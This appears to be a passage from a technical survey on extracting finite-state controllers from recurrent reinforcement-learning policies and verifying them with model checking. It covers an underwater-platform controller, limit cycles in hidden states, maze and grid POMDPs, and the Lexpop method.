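The policies so far choose from a handful of actions. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, extracted a machine from a policy that sets continuous thrust forces. The policy has to keep a simulated underwater platform as close as possible to a fixed point while the water pushes it around. The thrusters can exert up to 2 newtons in each of three directions, but the disturbance peaks at 2.6 to 3 newtons, so the policy can't hold the platform still and can only limit how far it drifts.

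In each direction, the disturbance is a sine wave whose strength, period and starting phase change from one ten-second episode to the next. The policy receives the platform's position and velocity but not the force acting on it, so it needs memory to work out the disturbance's pattern. Lu and Liu call the network a DOB-net ("disturbance observer network"). The version they analysed has a single GRU layer.

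Continuous actions make extraction difficult because two states of a Moore machine can merge only if they have the same action, and with continuous thrust nearly every step has a different one. Lu and Liu therefore trained a quantised bottleneck for the actions as well. With three code units, which allow 27 actions, the total penalty for drifting nearly doubled. With four units, which allow 81, the policy performed 31% worse than the original when they first inserted the bottlenecks for actions and observations, but only about 10% worse after further reinforcement learning.

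They added the hidden-state bottleneck $b_h$ last and trained it with the loss

$$L = \lVert h - b_h(h)\rVert + 10\,\lVert h - b_h(b_h(h))\rVert.$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second sends the vector through the bottleneck twice and penalises errors that remain or grow. This matters because the rebuilt vector goes back into the network, and the result passes through the bottleneck again at the next step. Lu and Liu report that this loss gave a more stable controller than the one Koul and colleagues used. With all three bottlenecks in place, total reward over 1,000 episodes was about 12% worse than the original network's, and the largest error in the last quarter of an episode was on average 8% greater.

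In 400 episodes, the network used 16,931 hidden-state codes, 15,619 observation codes and 80 of the 81 possible actions. Minimisation reduced the states to 114, although the paper elsewhere gives 91. A Moore machine with 80 actions needs at least 80 states, so few are left to represent anything besides the current action. This small number of states is weak evidence that the policy needs little memory, because the transition table has about 264 million cells, one for each pair of state and observation codes, and the 80,000 recorded steps can fill at most 0.03% of them. With so many blank cells, minimisation can merge almost any two states that share an action.

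A machine with 114 states and 2,047 groups of observations was still too complicated to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the six "key" states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 episodes. They drew an arrow from one key state to another if the machine could get from the first to the second through states they had left out. The starting state applies almost no thrust. The other five apply full thrust in all three directions, each with a different combination of signs.

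In 14 of the 20 episodes, the machine settled into one of three repeating cycles of key states. When the disturbances in all three directions had similar periods and phases, the machine alternated between two states. It entered the key states only when the disturbance was close to the thrusters' limit, and the thrust was synchronised with the disturbance to counteract it. Lu and Liu compare this to hand-designed controllers for systems that often reach their limits. Those controllers also switch between a few modes.

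The method of selecting states may explain part of this result. Any policy that works against a force stronger than its thrusters will often use full thrust, so full-thrust states are the most likely to occur in nearly every episode. The cycles also had little time to repeat. If time in the paper's formula is in seconds, each disturbance has a period of four to eight seconds, so a ten-second episode contains at most two and a half repetitions. The six-state machine can't control the platform by itself, because it leaves out what happens between the key states. The 12% loss comes from adding the bottlenecks, not from using this machine.

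### Loops in the hidden state

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found repeating patterns in the hidden state without making it discrete, and describe them as limit cycles. A limit cycle is a closed path that a system repeats and returns to after a small disturbance. A clock's pendulum follows one because the clock's mechanism restores its usual swing after a nudge. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but it has no limit cycle because a nudge permanently changes the size of its swing.

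The policies in this study navigated small mazes or played Procgen games, which are arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. None controlled a physical system. In the maze task, the agent sees only the nine cells around it and makes several attempts at the same maze. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. After a few attempts it takes the same route every time, and its hidden state traces one closed loop per attempt, ending within about 0.00001 of where it began.

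To test whether the loops attract nearby states, Li, Wu and colleagues ran pairs of almost identical copies and measured the average growth rate of the distance between them. If the distance is $\delta_0$ at first and $\delta_K$ after $K$ steps, the rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

Over 1,000 steps, the rate was negative for trained networks, meaning that the copies moved closer together, and positive for random ones. A system that comes to rest at a single point also has a negative rate, so the evidence for a limit cycle depends on the closed loops as well.

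In most of the environments tested, hidden states also returned to the loop after random noise was added. The exceptions were Bossfight and Bigfish, where the hidden state sometimes wandered for a long time. These games have moving enemies or fish, and their observations don't settle into a short repeating sequence.

Repetition in the observations is central to the explanation that Li, Wu and colleagues give. Suppose that the same observation always brings any two hidden states in some region closer together, by at least a factor $c<1$, and never takes them out of the region. If the observations repeat every $T$ steps, distances shrink by at least $c^T$ over each period. It follows that exactly one hidden state $h^*$ in the region returns to itself after $T$ steps, and the others approach it:

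$$\lVert h_{kT}-h^*\rVert \le c^{kT}\lVert h_0-h^*\rVert.$$

For example, suppose the memory is a single number. At each step, the network halves it, then alternately adds 1 and −1. Starting from 0, the memory goes through 1, −0.5, 0.75, −0.625 and 0.6875, and approaches a loop between 2/3 and −2/3. It approaches the same loop from any other starting value. In the network in Kolen's objection, by contrast, nearby hidden states moved apart under identical input.

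But if the whole space of hidden states contracted like this, the network would eventually forget everything except its recent observations. A policy that remembers a cue needs several separate regions, each with its own loop. Li, Wu and colleagues found many loops when they started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful attempt. Most of these loops were "ghost orbits", which were stable only because the observations were fixed in advance. The network's actions in these loops didn't match the recorded ones, so an agent actually moving through the maze would have left the route and received different observations.

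The same check applies to a cycle in an extracted machine. The cycle describes lasting behaviour only if its actions lead the environment to produce the observations that keep the machine in the cycle.

### When a ring of states is enough

A ring of discrete states describes a limit cycle well if the hidden state passes through the same cells in the same order every time and small deviations die out before they reach a neighbouring cell. Each cell must also have a single action. In the one-number example, two states are enough, one for positive and one for negative values.

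The ring doesn't show how quickly the system recovers from a disturbance. If the network only switched between $h$ and $-h$, it would have the same two-state ring but would never correct an error in the size of $h$.

It also leaves out how different loops relate. In the maze policies, similar routes had loops close together in hidden-state space. In one policy, the distances between routes and the distances between their loops had a correlation of 0.95. A loop's position also affects behaviour. When Li, Wu and colleagues gave an agent only the parts of a successful hidden state most closely related to the route, and randomised the rest, it typically settled on the optimal route after about 50 steps instead of 250. A machine with a separate ring for each route would lose which routes are similar.

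Some repeating behaviour doesn't fit a single ring. If the disturbance on the underwater platform has a period of four seconds in one direction and five in another, the combined pattern repeats only every twenty seconds, twice the length of an episode. The order in which the policy needs its full-thrust states can therefore change during an episode. This may be why one of Lu and Liu's episodes moved from one cycle to another, and why others showed no clear cycle.

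A ring of states can also appear without a limit cycle. The pruned Acrobot machine alternates between two states while the arm swings higher and higher instead of repeating the same motion.

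## Maze and grid navigation: extracting a controller and verifying it

Danesh and colleagues could judge their Lunar Lander machines only by averaging scores over many runs, which can easily miss a rare crash. For an environment with finitely many states and known probabilities, a computer can calculate exactly how often a finite-state controller succeeds without running it. Carr and colleagues built an extraction method around this calculation in 2020. Carr, Jansen and Topcu extended it in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Their agents cross mazes and grids while observing only a small part of their surroundings.

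### From a controller to a Markov chain

The calculation uses the Markov chain that a controller and a POMDP form together. The probability of moving from one pair $(s,n)$ of environment state and memory node to another is

$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big)=\sum_{a\in A}\alpha(a\mid n,O(s))\;T(s'\mid s,a)\;\eta(n'\mid n,O(s),a).$$

The three factors are the probabilities that the controller chooses action $a$, that the environment then moves to $s'$, and that the controller moves to node $n'$. In the controllers that Carr and colleagues extract, the new node depends on the action and the observation that follows it, so $O(s')$ replaces $O(s)$ in the last factor. The agent never sees $s$, but whoever does the calculation can use it because they have the model.

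Let $x(s,n)$ be the probability of eventually reaching a target from the pair $(s,n)$. It is 1 if $s$ is a target, and 0 if no possible sequence of moves leads from the pair to a target. For every other pair,

$$x(s,n)=\sum_{s',n'}P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big)\,x(s',n').$$

Each pair gives one linear equation, and a computer can solve very large systems of these equations. The controller's value is the average of $x(s,n_0)$ over the possible starting states. The equations for the expected number of steps are the same, except that every step adds 1 and targets have the value 0.

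The T-maze shows how this works. Suppose each move down the corridor succeeds with probability 0.97, leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.02, and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. If $x_i$ is the two-node controller's chance of success from corridor cell $i$, then

$$x_i = 0.97\,x_{i+1}+0.02\,x_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i=\frac{0.97}{0.98}\,x_{i+1}.$$

The controller always turns the right way at the junction, so its chance of success there is 1. Ten moves earlier, the chance is $(0.97/0.98)^{10}$, or about 0.90. Estimating that chance by simulation to within 0.001 would take more than 300,000 runs.

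The junction after a right cue can be paired with either node. The pair with node 1 has value 1, and the pair with node 0 has value 0 because node 0 turns left. The two-node controller never reaches the pair with node 0. A one-node controller that always turns left reaches it after every right cue that doesn't end in a collision, so that controller's overall value is only 0.45.

### Requirements on a whole run

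The number 0.90 is the probability that the agent avoids obstacles until it reaches the target. Engineers write requirements like this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about an entire run of a system. If $G$ is a set of target states and $X$ a set of obstacles, some typical formulas are:

| Formula | A run satisfies it if the agent |
|---|---|
| $\Diamond G$ | reaches $G$ at some point |
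| $\neg\Diamond X$ | never enters $X$ |
| $\neg X\ \mathsf{U}\ G$ | reaches $G$ and doesn't enter $X$ before then |
| $\Box\Diamond G$ | keeps returning to $G$ forever |

$\mathsf{U}$ stands for "until". To calculate the probability of $\neg X\ \mathsf{U}\ G$, a model checker gives every obstacle the value 0 and solves the equations above. A full requirement also sets a limit, such as a probability of at least 0.9.

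Checking a controller in this way is far easier than finding one. Carr and colleagues note that model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can handle Markov chains with up to billions of states. However, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy meets a given requirement. They therefore use a recurrent network to generate a candidate controller and model checking to test whether it meets the requirement. A controller that passes this check is reliable, but the method may fail to find one even when one exists.

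### Extract, check, repair

The training data come from a teacher that sees everything. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a good policy for the environment as if the agent could see its true state. Run this policy, record only the observations and actions, and train an LSTM network to predict the actions.
2. Insert a quantised bottleneck with $B$ units for the hidden state, which allows at most $3^B$ codes. The environment has a finite set of observations, so they don't need a bottleneck.
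3. Run the network and make a memory node out of every code that occurs. Record which node follows each combination of node, action and new observation. For each node and observation, copy the network's action probabilities.
4. Combine the controller with the POMDP and model-check the resulting Markov chain. If it meets the requirement, stop.
5. If it doesn't, collect the critical pairs, which are the pairs of node and environment state from which the controller does too badly. These form the counterexample.
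6. Calculate the average entropy of the controller's action probabilities at the critical pairs.
7. If the average is above a threshold, retrain the network on new runs that start from the critical states. If it is below the threshold, add a unit to the bottleneck. Then extract again.

The entropy of a set of action probabilities $\mu$ is

$$H(\mu)=-\sum_{a\in A}\mu(a)\log_{|A|}\mu(a).$$

The entropy is 0 if the controller always chooses the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. Carr and colleagues interpret high entropy at a critical pair as a sign that the network's choice is arbitrary because it was trained on too few examples. If the entropy is low, the controller is making a definite choice that turns out badly, and a likely reason is that one node covers histories that need different actions. The outline in their 2020 paper reverses the rule in step 7, but their detailed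 description, their worked example and the 2021 version all follow the order given here.

The worked example uses the three lookalike states and the required probability of 0.9. The agent starts in each state with probability 1/3. Suppose the first extraction gives a one-node controller that always goes up. It succeeds from one starting state and never from the other two, so model checking returns 1/3. The counterexample consists of the two failing states, each paired with the single node. The controller's action is certain at both, so the entropy is 0, below the threshold of 0.5, and the rule is to add memory. A second node lets the controller alternate between up and down. To meet the requirement, alternating has to work from all three starting states, since each accounts for a third of the runs.

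The same example shows that the entropy rule can't distinguish a poorly trained network from one that faces a truly ambiguous observation. In the 2021 version, Carr and colleagues list three training runs for this example. The teacher sees the true state and starts with "up" in two runs and "down" in one. A network trained on these runs gives "up" a probability of 0.67 at the first step. The entropy of this choice is about 0.92, so the rule would treat it as a sign of too little training. But the network has learned its data as well as possible, because the three states look the same to it.

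Retraining partly accounts for this by changing the teacher. For each observation, Carr and colleagues choose a single set of action probabilities that maximises the chance of success in the worst of the states that share the observation. The new teacher therefore can't depend on differences the agent can't observe. However, if "up" succeeds in one of two such states and "down" in the other, the teacher's best choice is to give each action equal probability, which has the highest possible entropy.

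Some experimental evidence also supports the rule. Controllers with more memory made more arbitrary choices when there were few training runs, and fewer when there were many. Adding memory to a poorly trained network therefore seems to create nodes in which the network hasn't learned what to do.

### Results on mazes and grids

Carr and colleagues tested the method on three families of tasks:

- In Maze(c), the agent starts at a random place in a maze with c + 2 rows and detects only the walls next to it. It has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible.
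- In Grid(c), the agent starts at a random place in a square grid with sides of length c. It has to reach the top right corner as quickly as possible, but observes only whether it has arrived.
- In Navigation(c), the agent has to cross a grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. It sees only obstacles near it. The model has $c^4$ states, one for each combination of the agent's position and the moving obstacle's position.

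They compared the results with those of two solvers that compute near-optimal policies directly from the model, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, and with those of their group's previous method, from *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). In that method, too, a network supplies the actions, but a person designs the controller's memory. The table gives average costs for Maze and Grid, where lower is better, and probabilities of success for Navigation. A dash means that the solvers ran out of memory or couldn't handle the task.

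| Task | States | Extracted: nodes, result | Handcrafted: nodes, result | Best solver result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 2, 4.33 | 2, 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Maze(2) | 14 | 3, 5.34 | 3, 5.31 | 5.23 |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3, 13.29 | 6, 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 5, 23.02 | 11, 100.21 | – |
| Grid(3) | 9 | 3, 2.90 | 2, 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9, 5.91 | 4, 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16, 35.32 | 24, 531.05 | – |
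| Navigation(4) | 256 | 8, 0.92 | 8, 0.92 | 0.93 (a bound) |
| Navigation(10) | 10,000 | 8, 0.90 | 4, 0.85 | – |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9, 0.98 | 4, 0.96 | – |

SolvePOMDP was faster than extraction and gave better results on every Maze and Grid task it could finish. It solved Maze(1) in 0.3 seconds, while extraction took 80 seconds and gave a slightly worse controller. But extraction still works on larger problems. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on Navigation(5), which has 625 states. The extracted controller reaches its target with a probability of 0.98 on Navigation(20), which has over 600 times as many states as the largest Navigation task PRISM-POMDP could handle.

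Carr and colleagues write that their controllers come within 2% of the optimum. This is true or nearly true for the smallest tasks, but the controllers for Maze(5) and Grid(5) cost 10% and 9% more than the best solutions. They may have compared Maze(5) with PRISM-POMDP's result of 13.00, which the extracted controller exceeds by about 2%. But that result is only a bound, and SolvePOMDP found a much better policy. The largest tasks have no solver result to compare with.

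For Grid, a short calculation can replace the missing solver results. The agent learns nothing until it arrives, so a controller with two nodes that simply alternates between "right" and "up" is a natural candidate. If the agent starts $i$ columns and $j$ rows away from the goal, it arrives after $\max(2i-1,\,2j)$ steps. Assume that an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and that no run starts at the goal. The average over all starting places is then

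$$\frac{c\,(8c-1)}{6\,(c+1)}.$$

For grids with sides of 3, 4 and 5, this gives 2.88, 4.13 and 5.42, exactly matching the solvers' results. For Grid(25) it gives 31.89 steps, so this two-node controller beats the extracted sixteen-node controller, which needs 35.32. Even a one-node controller that chooses "right" or "up" with equal probability needs only about 33 steps on average. The handcrafted controller's 531.05 is therefore a very weak baseline, and the extracted controller's sixteen nodes don't mean that the task needs much memory.

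In Navigation, extraction beats the handcrafted memory by at most 0.05, and the 2021 version makes the comparison less certain. For Navigation(10), that version lists 0.85 instead of 0.90 for the extracted controller and 0.83 for handcrafted controllers with two or eight nodes, a difference of only 0.02. The extracted controller's listed running time is the same in both versions to a hundredth of a second.

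Model checking takes very little of the total time. For Navigation(5), Carr and colleagues report a total of 312 seconds, of which training took 206, extraction 80 and model checking about 2. In the 2021 version, they suggest extracting several controllers from the same network because extraction is partly random, although they always reported their first result. Choosing the best of several would be safe because model checking calculates each controller's value, whereas the best of many simulated scores tends to be high partly by luck.

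### What the 2021 version changed

"Task-aware" in the title of the 2021 paper refers to requirements that have several stages. In one set of tasks, called Slippery, a robot that sometimes slips sideways has to travel back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle. It must work out where it is and remember which place it visited last, and the network has to store both in the same hidden state.

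Carr and colleagues separate the two by translating the LTL formula into a Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks how far a run has progressed through the task. The automaton accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which of its states it visits infinitely often. They then combine each environment state $s$ with an automaton state $q$. The critical pairs become triples $(n,s,q)$, so new training runs can start from both the place and the stage of the task where the controller fails.

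This raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85 on a 4 × 4 grid and from 0.89 to 0.91 on a 5 × 5 grid. PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90 and 0.93. On larger grids the controllers already succeeded with a probability of at least 0.98, and the automaton made no difference. The automaton also hardly matters for Navigation, because avoiding obstacles until reaching the target is a task with only one stage. Carr and colleagues report about 150% additional computing time, but in their results for Slippery the increase ranges from 11% to 132%.

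They trained the network for the 20 × 20 grid on runs from a 10 × 10 grid. This is possible because the observations describe where obstacles are relative to the agent, so they mean the same thing on both grids. The 0.98 is still the exact value for the 20 × 20 model, since model checking uses only the finished controller and the full model. In the same way, they obtained a controller that succeeds with probability 0.97 on a 30 × 30 grid, which took about 17 hours. A 40 × 40 grid exceeded their limit of 100,000 seconds, mainly because of the time needed to build and check the Markov chain.

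The weakest results came from RockSample, in which a Mars rover earns a reward for drilling good rocks and can use a noisy sensor to check a rock first. On the three versions tested, the extracted controllers earned between 9% and 22% less than SolvePOMDP's policies, and less than the handcrafted controllers every time. This happened because the network imitates a teacher that sees the true state, including which rocks are good. The teacher never checks a rock, so the network never learns to check one either. The researchers had to force the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time.

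This problem affects any task in which the agent must act to get information. In a T-maze where the agent had to open a box to see the cue, a teacher that already knew the cue would walk past the box. Model checking would show that the controller succeeds only half the time, but retraining with the same kind of teacher wouldn't fix it. Carr and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning as a possible future training method, and Hudák and colleagues have since used it for larger problems.

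### What the guarantee applies to

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the controller, not the network. Two histories that lead to the same controller node can leave the network in different hidden states, so the network may choose different actions after them, which the controller can't do. A robot running the network would therefore have no guarantee, even if the controller had been verified.

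The guarantee is still useful if the robot runs the controller instead of the network. The controller is a complete policy, because its tables determine the action probabilities and the next node for every situation that can arise. Once it passes the check, the network is no longer needed. This is the one case that Kolen exempted from his criticism.

Deploying the controller also removes much of the problem of wrongly filled blanks in the transition table, which probably caused the losses in Lunar Lander. Here, too, simulated runs may miss some combinations of node, action and observation, and someone has to choose entries for them. A bad entry can make the controller worse, but the model checker calculates the controller's value with that entry in place, so the result reflects any loss before anyone uses the controller.

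Neither the method nor the results show how closely the controller resembles the network. Carr and colleagues compare their controllers with solvers and with handcrafted controllers, but don't list the values of the networks themselves, so a poor result could come from the network or from the extraction. This matters little to someone who only wants a good controller, but a user who has to deploy the network itself needs a different method, such as the sampling approach in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies as an open challenge.

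Even when the calculation is correct, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment. In the T-maze with collisions, the model assumes a collision risk of 0.01 per move, which gives a success probability of 0.90. If the true risk is 0.02 and the chance of a successful move is correspondingly lower, the controller succeeds with a probability of about 0.81.

For a real system, errors in the model are likely to be larger than this. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a simulated car that has to reach a destination without speeding near a pedestrian. Their model assumes that red traffic lights turn green with probability 0.1 at each step and that the pedestrian moves at random. Real pedestrians react to traffic, so a probability calculated from this model might not hold on a real street. An engineer can reduce the risk by giving the model a range for each uncertain probability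 and checking the controller against the worst case within those ranges, but this doesn't protect against behaviour that the model leaves out.

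## Large planning problems: controllers extracted from reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a teacher that sees the environment's true state, so the networks never learned to look for information the teacher already had. Lexpop, a method by Hudák and colleagues, has no teacher. It uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent policy that receives only the agent's observations. It then extracts a finite-state controller from the policy and passes it to a model checker, which computes the controller's exact value.

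The largest problem tried with Lexpop has 520,000 states. Carr and colleagues' 30 × 30 grid is larger, at 810,000 states, but it took about 17 hours, while Lexpop takes about half an hour per problem for training and extraction. The tasks and computers differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Learning from a model without planning in it

Lexpop requires a complete model of the environment, although its network learns only from simulated runs. Hudák and colleagues read the model with the model checker Storm and convert it into a simulator that runs 256 copies of the environment at once. They then train an LSTM network with 32 memory values using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

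Ignoring a known model can save computation, because planning with it directly is computationally demanding. Many planning methods use a belief, which lists the probability of each state the environment could be in after a given history. The work of updating a belief grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. A simulated run, by contrast, only has to track one state at a time.

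Reinforcement learning also requires some compromises. Hudák and colleagues want to maximise the total reward regardless of when it arrives, but training was unstable unless they discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step. At that rate, a reward 600 steps away counts for 5% of its value. They also add an artificial reward for reaching the goal. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state during training, the simulator carries out a random available action instead, and the network receives no indication of the switch. These changes may lead to a worse policy, but they don't distort the final result because the model checker uses the original objective.

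### Merging histories with similar futures

Lexpop offers two extraction methods. Both work from about a million recorded steps and ignore the network's hidden states.

Alergia is an algorithm from 1994 for learning probabilistic automata from examples. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to systems that respond to inputs. For a policy, the inputs are observations and the responses are actions. The algorithm arranges recorded runs of the policy in a tree, with one node for each history that occurs, and counts how often each action follows that history. It then merges nodes if what follows them is statistically similar.

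Suppose a robot receives the same observation at every step and either goes or waits. A hundred runs of two steps each give three nodes with data:

| History so far | Next action: go | Next action: wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 20 |
| go | 60 | 20 |
| wait | 20 | 0 |

The policy went 80% of the time at the start and 75% of the time after going once. Mao and colleagues accept two such shares as equal if

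$$|p_1-p_2| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\Big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the visits to each node, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strict the test is. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit here is 0.29, so a difference of 0.05 passes. The algorithm also has to compare whatever follows each node, but in this case the recordings contain nothing further that conflicts.

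After the merge, "go" leads from the starting node back to itself, and the counts add up to 140 for "go" and 40 for "wait". The histories "wait" and "go, wait" now both end with a "wait" from the same node, so the algorithm must also merge the nodes they lead to. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) call this an implied merge in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*. AALpy is the software library that Hudák and colleagues use for Alergia.

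The robot always went after waiting, compared with 80% of the time at the start. This difference of 0.20 also passes, because the limit is 0.44 with only 20 visits. The resulting controller has a single node and waits with probability 0.2 at every step, so it sometimes waits twice in a row, which the recorded policy never did.

Hudák and colleagues therefore replace this test with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if both nodes had the same probabilities. For the start and "wait" nodes, the result is 4.8, above the usual cutoff of 3.84, so they stay separate and the controller now has two nodes. In node 0, the controller goes with probability 0.78 and otherwise waits and moves to node 1. In node 1, it always goes and returns to node 0. The stricter test makes controllers slightly larger and slower to verify.

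No evidence supports the return to node 0. The recordings stop after two steps, and Mao and colleagues' test accepts any merge if one of the nodes has no data.

This rule can erase a memory. In the T-maze, the starting node has data only for cues, and the nodes after the two cues have data only for corridor cells. Mao and colleagues run every test on the original tree, and their nodes carry output labels that can block a merge. Without those labels, their procedure could merge both nodes after the cues with the starting node, because neither shares an observation with it. The controller would then lose the cue and turn at random. Testing each node against the partly merged machine instead would show that the two cues lead to different turns, and would give the correct two-node controller.

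With unlimited data, Alergia recovers the finite-state controller behind a network's behaviour if there is one. A million steps may be far too few when there are many observations, because Alergia decides whether to merge nodes by comparing their action counts separately for each observation. On a problem with 158,000 observations, each occurs only about six times on average in a million steps. Nodes will then often merge because there is too little data to tell them apart.

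### A surrogate network with a fixed number of nodes

The other extraction method trains a second network to imitate the first. Hudák and colleagues call this surrogate a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. Between steps, its memory passes through a layer with one output per memory node. They designed it to mend three faults of the three-valued bottlenecks of Koul and colleagues:

- The number of possible codes in a bottleneck grows exponentially with its units. With one output per node, the user sets the maximum number of nodes directly.
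- A bottleneck's code always leads to one definite next code. The surrogate gives a probability for each next node, so it can represent random memory updates.
- Rounding makes it necessary to train a bottleneck with the biased straight-through gradient. The surrogate uses a smooth approximation instead.

The approximation starts from a way of drawing random choices. The network gives node $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the node's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell_i}$. If one adds a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to every score and picks the highest total, each node comes up with exactly its own probability. But picking the highest total has the same drawback as rounding, because a small change in a score usually changes nothing. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the pick with a blend in which node $i$ has the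 weight

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ determines how close the blend is to a definite choice. If two nodes have totals of 1.2 and 0.9, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43 at a temperature of 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1. Every weight changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust all the scores. Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature during training.

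This doesn't entirely remove the third fault. The gradient is correct for a network whose memory can blend nodes, but the finished controller is always in exactly one node, so the two still differ at any temperature above 0.

To obtain the controller, Hudák and colleagues carry out four steps for every combination of a node $n$ and an observation $z$:

1. Write $n$ as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its place.
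2. Feed this list and $z$ into the surrogate, which returns action probabilities and a hidden state.
3. Pass the hidden state through the Gumbel layer to get the probability of each next node.
4. Enter the action probabilities and next-node probabilities in the controller's table under $(n, z)$.

They then delete nodes that the controller can't reach.

The surrogate learns only to choose the same actions as the original network, so its nodes needn't correspond to anything in that network's hidden state. It is also larger than the original network. Hudák and colleagues wanted it to represent as much of the policy as possible without using memory, so they randomly switched off parts of its recurrent layer during training. A fact that the original network stores may therefore be missing from the surrogate if the surrogate can perform well enough without it.

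Hudák and colleagues also tried to train the surrogate itself with PPO, which would have made the original network unnecessary. The discrete memory hampered exploration, and the surrogate learned much more slowly.

### Comparison with a solver

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues introduced in *Search and Explore* (2023). SAYNT alternates between two ways of planning from a model. One explores beliefs up to a certain depth and uses a simple controller from there on. The other searches directly through small controllers. A controller from the search takes over where the exploration stops, and the policy from the exploration guides the next search. On a test problem where the goal was to minimize steps, exploration alone gave 18,870 steps and search alone gave 8,223. Adding the searched controller to the exploration reduced this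 to 6,471, and repeating the cycle led to the optimum of 4,805.

SAYNT had 30 minutes for each problem. Lexpop trained for about 23 minutes and then extracted a controller in two to eight minutes. The last three rows of the table are probabilities of success and the others are expected rewards, so higher values are better throughout. Lexpop's figures are averages of the middle half of ten runs.

| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia: value (nodes) | Surrogate: value (nodes) |
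|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
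| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Lexpop clearly outperformed SAYNT on the five largest problems. SAYNT had to explore so many beliefs on these problems that it hardly improved an initial memoryless policy on the very largest. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly on maze-10.

SAYNT won on rocks-16 because reinforcement learning had not found a good policy. The network's value was −48.17, already 11 points behind SAYNT's before extraction, and the surrogate lost only another half point, so better extraction wouldn't have helped. On maze-10, the network scored higher than SAYNT, but extraction lost the advantage.

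The controllers' values in this table are exact, but Hudák and colleagues estimated the networks' values from simulated runs of up to 600 steps. They counted unfinished runs as failures, so a network that needs more than 600 steps to succeed would look worse than it is.

The surrogates performed almost as well as the neural networks, and better than Alergia on rocks-16 and the two network problems. Their small size also saves time, since verification took up to six times as long with an Alergia controller. Hudák and colleagues set the maximum at three nodes in advance, and every surrogate used all three, so that number is not a finding about the policies. They don't report results for surrogates with one node, which would show how much memory, if any, these problems need.

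### Three nodes and 474,000 table entries

A controller with three memory nodes sounds easy to understand, but each node needs an instruction for every observation. The number of possible entries in the table is the number of nodes times the number of observations:

| Problem | Nodes | Observations | Table entries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 3 | 22 | 66 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 3 | 889 | 2,667 |
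| intercept-16 | 3 | 21,000 | 63,000 |
| evade-n17 | 3 | 158,000 | 474,000 |

The table for maze-10 would fit on a page. The table for evade-n17 would take more than five days to read at one entry per second, and each entry contains up to seven action probabilities and three next-node probabilities. Even the twenty-node Alergia controller for maze-10 has at most 440 entries, about a thousandth as many as the evade-n17 table.

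Evade-n17 has on average only two states per observation, so the current observation is often nearly enough to identify the true state. The policy therefore consists mostly of how the controller responds to observations, and its three nodes describe only a small part of it. A reader could work out what each node stands for and still be unable to predict the agent's next action.

Random choices add to the difficulty. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn in their work on SAYNT that randomised policies are harder to predict, and therefore harder to test and explain. Lexpop's controllers can choose both their actions and their next nodes at random. Hudák and colleagues point out that SAYNT's controllers have a more complicated structure, because they combine finite-state controllers with randomised policies based on beliefs. The structural comparison is fair, but a table with 474,000 entries is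 still unreadable.

The table could be much shorter if many observations call for the same response. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* summarises such tables as trees of simple questions, and Hudák and colleagues plan to extract policies as programs. A model checker can process all 474,000 entries, so the controller can be verified even if nobody can read it.

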